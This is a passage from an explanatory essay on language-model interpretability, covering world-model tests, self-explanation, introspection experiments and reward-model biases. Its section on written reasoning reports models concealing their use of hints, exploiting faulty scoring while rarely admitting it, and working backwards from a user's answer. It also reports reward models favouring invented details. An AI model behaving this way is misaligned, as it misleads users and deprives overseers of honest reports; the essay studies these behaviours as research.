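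Their test concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. Someone who thinks of Othello in terms of boards should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists of moves leading to the same board share a label.
2. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists.
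3. The copy labels other lists, and the researchers repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels.
4. They check how often the copies give matching labels to lists that lead to the same board, and different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

The table compares a network already trained on Othello moves with one of the same design that started from random weights. In the middle columns, 1 is perfect and 0 means the network's answers are uninformative. For the last column, the researchers trained both networks to predict whether the board had more black or white discs.

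| Network | Same label for the same board | Different labels for different boards | Which colour has more discs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6 |

Learning Othello made the network no more consistent about identical boards and worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the network was most likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense because its training rewarded it only for predicting legal moves.

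The last column shows that learning Othello raised the network's accuracy on the new task by 20 points, so it must have learned something about the board that it can use for other purposes. Across the ten networks for which Vafa and colleagues published figures, the correlation between bias towards the board and accuracy in counting discs, recalculated from those figures, is about −0.48, so networks with a stronger bias tended to do worse. Vafa and colleagues say that such networks do better on new tasks like this one, but they report the correlations without their signs. The bias test and the new tasks therefore seem to measure different things, and failing the bias test doesn't show that a network has learned nothing usable about the board.

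### Orbits without forces

The best-known part of Vafa and colleagues' study is about planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to things that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as falling apples and the tides.

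Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version of the experiment, the network trained on forces from about 9,000 solar systems, plus two forces from each test system. The masses in a system never change, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance to predict the other forces. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and one was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same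 program found the correct law every time when it was run on the predictions of a very simple method that was given the masses, positions and velocities.

The odd results show only that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. The program will find some formula for any set of bad predictions, so its output doesn't mean that the network was calculating cosines of cosines. The results are still good evidence that a model can predict orbits very well without being able to use the law that governs them.

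Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have certainly read about Newton's law. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. This resembles potemkin understanding, but the models had to recognise that the law was relevant as well as apply it, and the test covered only five solar systems.

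In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the orbit network caused much of the trouble. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network began with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and after training, a linear probe could recover only a rough map of space from it. Without an accurate map, the network would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

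Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many recent positions each network could use. They then used probes to look for the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit. The table shows the approximate fraction of the variation in each quantity that the best probe could explain.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
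| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only a planet's current position and velocity, which two observed positions are enough to work out. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and follow it to predict where the planet goes next. This gave better predictions because small errors in any one position matter less.

Liu and colleagues call the second kind of network a curve-fitter and say it effectively memorises its training data. That seems unfair, because Kepler's ellipse is a compact rule that covers every undisturbed orbit, including orbits nobody has seen, although it fails if a second star passes by. A network that used this rule would have principled understanding of orbits without understanding gravity. So a model that fails to apply one rule may be following a different rule rather than a patchwork of shortcuts.

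However, Liu and colleagues made the force easier to represent by keeping the sun's pull the same in every orbit. They also relied on probes, which can detect information in a network but can't show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues tested their network by training it to predict forces, and Liu and colleagues don't report doing the same. We therefore don't know whether the network with the near-perfect force representation would have passed that test.

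### Rules and shortcuts in one model

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that rules and shortcuts coexist in the same model. They think we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than how much language models in general understand. They add that the mechanism matters for how far we can trust a model, since we can't tell from a right answer whether a rule or a shortcut produced it.

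There is good evidence that a rule and shortcuts can coexist in one model. Nanda and colleagues' small network contained both memorised answers and a general circuit for thousands of passes through its data, and GPT-J seems to combine a clock with other methods. There is less evidence that language models have rules as clean as that network's. The network had a single task and strong pressure to find a compact solution, while the best example from a language model is a partly understood method for adding numbers below 100.

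One objection is that using many shortcuts isn't understanding, even when they give the right answers. Understanding a principle means seeing how it accounts for many cases, and a neuron for even numbers or a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't explain why 226 minus 68 is 158. We also have little reason to expect the shortcuts to give right answers outside the range of cases they were learned from.

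But people also use a mix of methods for arithmetic. In 1984, the psychologists Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found that people reject a false sum more quickly when the answer is odd but should be even, as in 2 + 2 = 5, or the reverse. Llama 3 uses a very similar heuristic. Robert Siegler's studies showed that the same child may solve a problem by counting on their fingers one day and recall the answer the next. If an accountant knows 7 plus 8 by heart and spots some errors by checking whether a total is odd, we don't conclude that she fails to understand addition.

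Beckmann and Queloz say that models differ from people in using such varied mechanisms in parallel. These studies suggest that the difference is smaller, and that it may lie in control over which mechanism is used. The accountant also knows a general method, and can turn to it when she doubts a shortcut or the numbers get too long. The physics students who misjudged the truck and the car could recite Newton's third law, but we would say they understood it only partly, because their intuition overrode it. By the same standard, a model with both a rule and shortcuts understands the principle to the extent that it follows the rule when the two conflict.

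Nikankin and colleagues tested models that answered immediately, without writing out any steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can add long numbers column by column and use shortcuts only for the single digits. The general method would then be in the written steps, as it is for a person with pencil and paper. To test whether that method determines the answer, researchers could strengthen a misleading heuristic inside the model and see whether the model corrects the error in its written steps.

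## Whether a model can describe its own internal workings

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be the easiest way to find out, but the reply is useful only if it depends on the process it describes. In a few cases, researchers can now check this by comparing the model's account with the computation they find inside it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. The first path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The second path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

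When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. They think the model's explanation differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the school method. It learned addition itself because correct answers improved its predictions, and this kind of training can produce a method that textbooks don't describe.

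To find the two paths, the researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network related to the sparse autoencoder. It takes what goes into the model's perceptron layers and predicts what comes out, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
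2. They put these features in place of the perceptrons and run the resulting replacement model on a prompt. Attention stays exactly as it was in the original run, and error terms make up any difference between the two models' activations.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.
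4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its answers change as the graph predicts.

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. The error terms have no interpretation, and researchers group the features partly by judgement. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The graph is therefore better evidence for the two paths than against a third one. The error terms could in principle contain a small carrying mechanism.

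The two accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2, so that the last digit became 3. A model that carried would have nothing to carry and should answer 83, while a model that combined the last digit with a size near 92 should answer 93. This difference counts against defending the model's account as a rougher description of the same process, even if, as Williams and colleagues argue, a network can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

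Lindsey and colleagues did a similar swap with journal citations. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out that the feature also controls the carry, because 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 9 both carry 1.

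### Whether reasoning written before the answer is more accurate

Claude explained its sum only after answering, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, which makes the reasoning more likely to be faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the answer. The model may still leave out important influences.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. After a correction for switches that happened by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the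 hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on tasks where a faulty scoring system rewarded any wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Circuit tracing can show how such an omission happens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the whole-number part of 5 × cos(23423) and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, so the answer was 4. According to the attribution graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 is 4. A reader would have taken the written steps for an independent check of that answer.

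Written reasoning can still be informative despite these results. A hint that names the answer is so easy to use that a model needn't write anything about it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished such cases from tasks that are too hard to do without writing out the steps, and found that models had trouble leaving out the relevant reasoning on the harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints that were hard to decode, and the models' written reasoning almost always showed the decoding. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) likewise found that a second model could usually judge a model's behaviour better from longer reasoning.

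So Chen and colleagues' low figures apply mainly to influences that a model can absorb in a single step. These include many that we would most like to know about, such as a user's opinion or a superficial feature of an answer.

### How people explain their own choices

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained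 that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in these situations sincerely report the most plausible reason for their choice without observing its actual cause. They draw that reason from general beliefs about why someone would choose a detergent. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the participants. Claude's account of how it computed its sum fits this pattern, since it describes how people usually add.

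Nisbett and Wilson thought people could often report the results of their thinking, such as what they were attending to or intended to do, but not the processes that produced them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud during a task can report its intermediate steps quite accurately. For example, an adult who adds 36 and 59 on paper can report carrying the 1.

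A model's correct explanation of its own workings may come from general knowledge, as Claude's would have if it had happened to use the school method. To show self-knowledge, a model has to describe its workings more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence could.

### Predicting and reporting trained behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict properties of the answers it would give to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the answer would favour a short-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour and asked it the same questions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly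 only 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

The result is good evidence that the model has some information about itself that the outsider lacks. But the model may get that information by working out its answer internally and then reporting its second character, which requires no knowledge of how it produces the answer. The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

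Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the reasons for their own choices. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as two flats, according to randomly chosen weights for features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights, and because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The models' reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at roughly 0.5 with the weights they had learned. Training them to report some weights accurately improved their reports about other choices.

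This is better than the shoppers managed with the stockings, although the tasks are very different. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has special access to the weights, because an outsider who had studied the same choices could also estimate them. The model might instead imagine a few choices, see which option it prefers and infer the weights from that.

### Noticing an injected concept

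A more direct test changes a model's activations and asks whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's report as introspective:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a language model only because its developers trained it to do so fails this condition.
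- The dependence must be internal, so the model can't simply infer its state from what it has already written.
- The model must register that it is in that state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it may write that it is thinking about love without having recognised anything until the word came out.

In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a user asked about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about, adding the vector while the model processed the question. To succeed, the model had to say yes before it mentioned the concept, and then name it correctly.

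Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate was probably no higher than about 3%. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. A general tendency to agree therefore can't explain the successes.

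Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the largest open versions of Qwen and Llama with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3. For Qwen and Llama, the table gives the highest rate at any layer, leaving out incoherent answers.

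| Model | Noticed an injection (%) | Noticed and named it correctly (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with refusals suppressed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |

The models detect an injection much more often than they can name the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. On this view, a model often names the concept correctly because the injection continues while the model writes, making the injected word more likely. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen named the concept far less often.

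*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports evidence that detection does depend on the concept. When researchers injected "programming" into a smaller Qwen model, it guessed the concept correctly 99.7% of the time, but it also guessed "programming" in 43% of the trials with other concepts. It guessed "love" correctly 38.9% of the time, eight times as often as it guessed "love" when something else had been injected. It almost never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment can't distinguish recognising a concept from becoming more likely to write its name.

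Even the detection results need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains. But a researcher who asked only the original question would have overestimated how well the model detects injections.

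Macar and colleagues traced how detection works in Gemma. By default, a set of "gate" features makes the model answer no. Other features respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes. The mechanisms for naming the concept are mostly separate and come later. These findings support Lederman and Mahowald's distinction, and the ability is more limited than the word "introspection" suggests.

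The ability also depends on training. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a different family of open models, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a small model to detect injections and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85% on concepts that weren't used in the training. So models may be poor at this partly because they haven't been trained to do it. But a model that can detect an injection may still be unable to explain how it added two numbers.

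Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary self-explanation. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it didn't belong, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude was more likely to say the word was intended. Its response evidently depended on those earlier activations and not just on whether the word made sense. But Claude was wrong when it said it had intended the word, because it hadn't chosen it, so even a report that depends on internal evidence can be false.

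### Reading activations as words

Researchers can also translate a model's activations into words instead of relying on the model's own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either now or later.

They first measured how a small change to an activation *h* in one layer affects the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian matrix records these effects. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then applied the same final step that the model uses to choose a token:

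word scores = softmax(W · norm(J*h*))

Here W turns final-layer activations into scores for each token, and "norm" rescales them. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's effect in a particular sentence.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model named it. They then swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model said it had thought of rugby. The swap was partly bound to work, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these directions. When it was given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the sentence nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed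 from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time.

They then tested whether every part of a concept's representation affects what the model reports. They split the vector for each concept into a part that the lens could express in words, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the part the lens could express put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A model therefore seems unable to report most of what it represents about a concept.

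This unavailable information can still affect what the model does. Given a passage in Spanish, the model identified the language and could name a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used one representation to answer questions about the language and another to write in it.

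A similar division might explain the mistaken account of 36 + 59. For a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. These are results, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report too. The features that look up the last digit may never become available in words, so the model would have to describe the school method when asked how it added the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test 36 + 59, so this explanation is a guess.

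Their study also suggests that a model's wrong guess, even one that looks arbitrary, may sometimes report a word that was active in the model, although no one injected it. When the researchers made a model begin its reply by claiming to have detected an injected thought, its most likely guess was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question.

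Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that Anthropic's study changed partly in response to their questions, so it has had some outside scrutiny. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active of these word directions, Claude used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and how a person felt on opening a letter. Its vivid self-descriptions therefore seem to draw on a general ability to write about experience, which suggests caution about what models say of their inner lives.

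### Translations that are fluent but wrong

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a question about spiders or a story in which a spider loses a leg. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. They can get fuller descriptions by training a language model to write them.

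In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers insert an activation from the other model into the oracle, ask a question such as which word that model is hiding, and train the oracle on cases where they know the answer. The oracles could recover secrets from models that other researchers had trained to conceal them, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from those models. In a natural-language autoencoder, by contrast, one network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

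Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods are more likely than a word list to produce claims that the activations don't support. An oracle is a language model with broad general knowledge. If it detects from an activation that a model is judging a haiku, it may report that the model is counting syllables, because that is how people judge haiku. The model might instead be relying on the number of lines. Rebuilding the activation helps catch such errors but doesn't rule them out. The second network could ignore a false sentence, or the two networks could learn to use ordinary words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand.

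Researchers can guard against this much as Nisbett and Wilson did, by comparing the oracle with an outside model given only the text. If the outside model describes the reasoning equally well, the oracle's description needn't have come from the activations. Researchers can also change an activation without changing the text and check whether the description changes to match. The best evidence would be a description that correctly predicts behavior nothing in the text suggests, such as the model accepting a poem of 5, 9 and 5 syllables as a haiku because it has three lines.

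Even a translation that passes these checks may describe only part of what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could break lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Swapping them changed the length Claude reported from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. An accurate account of those numbers would have explained the length Claude reported, but not how it broke lines at the right width.

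## What reward models prefer, and what their builders do not know

A reward model's only output is a number, the score it gives an answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, so whatever raises them tends to become more common in the answers people read. A reward model "prefers" one answer to another only in the sense that it scores that answer higher. It can't explain its scores, whereas we can ask a language model to explain its answer, though the explanation may be wrong.

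### From choices to scores

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. The raters follow written guidelines that often combine several aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, but the data record only which answer they chose.

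The developers then take an existing language model and replace its last step, which scores possible next tokens, with one that gives the whole answer a single score. In the common design that *BiasReducer* (2026) sets out, the score is:

r = w · *h* + b

Here *h* is the vector of activations that the network has computed from the prompt and the answer, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a prediction about which answer a person would choose:

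P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For each pair in the data, the training program computes a penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

penalty = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose answer A scores 4.0 and answer B scores 1.5. The gap is 2.5, and exp(−2.5) is about 0.082, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.082, or about 92%. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.08 and the weights hardly change, but if the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.58 and they change much more. When people choose one kind of answer over another about 92% of the time, the average penalty is smallest at a gap of 2.5.

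The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Reward models therefore end up on very different scales. When Christian and colleagues had ten of them score one-word answers to the same question, the average score was 16.6 for one model and −30.4 for another.

We also cannot tell from the gap why answer A is ahead. The score is 4.0 whether the reason is its accuracy, its length, or an opening compliment.

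### What the builders know

The builders of a reward model know which pairs they trained it on, what penalty they used, and how often its scores match people's choices on held-out pairs. They can also read every weight, but they often don't know which properties of an answer drive its score. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that "we often don't deeply understand what the RM [reward model] is actually rewarding".

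Developers have known for years that many reward models favour long answers, and some now train against this. But knowing a few such preferences does not give developers a full list or let them predict how a new kind of answer will score.

The score is just a sum, but its formula explains little because the numbers in *h* are unlabeled and each is the result of a very long computation. As *RewardExplainer* (2026) points out, comparing the scores of two answers shows which one the reward model prefers but not which features caused the difference.

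High average accuracy doesn't show what a reward model has learned to prefer. Suppose that raters always choose the more accurate answer, and that in nine pairs out of ten this is also the longer one. A reward model that measured only length would agree with the raters 90% of the time. It would do about as well on new pairs from the same source, but it would also give high scores to long, inaccurate answers. Training a language model against this reward model encourages such answers, so accuracy on the original pairs is a poor guide to how reliable the scores will be during training.

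### Triple spaces and invented details

One way to find out what drives a score is to change a single property of an answer and see whether the score moves. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated this for Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a public ranking called RewardBench 2 at the time. Their method works as follows:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, such as requests for political opinions, and the reward model scores the answers.
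2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests properties that might be raising the scores.
3. A third model makes counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of the answers with one property added and as little else changed as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, chooses the better one.
5. The program keeps the properties that raise the score most while making the answer worse in the judge's view, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

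The strength of a preference is the average difference in score between the two versions. Wang and colleagues call a preference a bias if the reward model favours the property and the judge doesn't. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. They tested these on new prompts, with rewrites from three different models, and confirmed 10.

The reward model also clearly favoured three of the other seven properties, but the judge didn't clearly disfavour them. For example, ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9, while the judge showed no preference either way. The reward model therefore favoured 13 of the 17 properties, and the count of 10 confirmed biases depends on the judge's preferences. One of those 10 is a bias towards suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, in case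 the topic is causing distress. People would disagree about whether that is patronising or considerate.

The strangest result is a preference for extra spaces, which nobody is likely to defend. In answers about politics, putting three spaces between words instead of one raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on which model did the rewriting, but the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. The researchers found this partly by luck, because a typing error in one sampled answer led the program to try spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

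They then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The table shows some of the results and the preference that each gap implies.

| What the user asks for | Change in score from triple spaces | Implied preference for triple spaces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a conspiracy theory | +2.37 | 91 |
| An opinion on politics | +1.39 | 80 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 | 75 |
| A how-to guide | +0.25 | 56 |
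| The solution to a maths problem | −1.42 | 19 |
| An explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 | 9 |
| A draft of a workplace email | −3.68 | 2 |

The effect was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, averaging only about +0.07 over all 20. Anyone who had tested triple spaces on a mixture of these prompts would have concluded that they had no effect on the reward model's scores. A preference that varies by topic can be sensible. The same reward model favours lists in how-to guides (+2.30) but not in general (+0.02), and many readers would share that preference. It is hard to think of a similar reason for the effect of spacing to vary by topic, and Wang and colleagues don't offer one.

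The preference for invented details is more worrying. For questions about events that never happened, the program found that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. One user asked whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC users play together. The original answer was that the model couldn't verify this, and the rewrite added a made-up statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested rewrites that added specific but false details of the supposed event. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, almost exactly the gap in the worked example, but the judge chose them only 15.6% of the time.

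The cause is less certain than the effect. Many of the printed examples start from a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", written by a small model. Almost any relevant sentence, true or invented, might improve the score of such an answer. The researchers told the rewriting models to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a one-line refusal makes it much longer. Adding a true sentence of equal length would be a useful control. Wang and colleagues warn that a property their program finds may be a special case of something more general.

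Rewrites can also change more than intended. When three models rewrote lists of TikTok video ideas in long paragraphs, the score rose by 6.37 for one model's rewrites but by only 0.27 and 0.99 for the other two. Using several rewriting models exposed the problem, and the use of long paragraphs is among the seven properties that failed.

### A test with planted biases

A search like this can miss biases, so Wang and colleagues planted some to test whether their program would find them. They chose three properties that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. For every answer with the property, they added a fixed amount to its score and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's. They also added random noise to both sets of scores. They then checked whether the language model's first suggestions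 included the planted property.

The model often identified the planted property, even when the noise was much larger than the property's effect. But if the property barely affected the scores, the model can't have worked it out from them. It may have suggested the three planted properties because they are among the best-known biases of reward models. Wang and colleagues accept that the model wasn't strictly looking for differences between high and low scores. The test also showed that the program does best when some of the sampled answers have the property and others don't. None of the original political answers had triple spaces, so the first step alone would probably never have suggested them. The program is therefore more likely to find biases that people already suspect.

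### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had each of ten leading open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they did not have to guess which properties to test. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "love", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this is probably because these words appear unusually often in answers that raters rejected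 as unsafe. If so, the models learned to give low scores to the words themselves instead of to the abuse that contained them.

The researchers compared the models' rankings with the preferences of more than 12,000 users of a website, who had chosen between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the users, meaning they agreed on about 65% of pairs, and 0.55 between two models, or about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first.

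We shouldn't conclude much from the odd favourites. Reward models learn from whole answers to ordinary requests, so a question about the greatest thing ever is very different from their training data. The website's users weren't a representative sample either, and they saw pictures. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because developers often treat reward models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable.

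Some of the disagreement between reward models comes from the language models they were built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into those about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and those about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama tended to favour the achievement words, and those built on Gemma the relationship words. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words.

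The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same human choices with the same settings, changing only the starting model. The difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable. So a developer could study every pair in the reward model's training data and still not find the source of a preference, because it came from text that another company had used years earlier to train the starting model.

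### How a preference reaches users

When developers train a language model on these scores, high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, the training program usually also penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues gives the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

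The constant β sets how closely the model follows the scores. If β is 1 and one answer scores 2.5 points higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 12. But an answer the model almost never writes will still be very rare after becoming 12 times more likely. This is why Wang and colleagues caution that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found. Chatbots don't normally put three spaces between words, so training has little of that behavior to reinforce, but they do sometimes invent details, which training could make more common.

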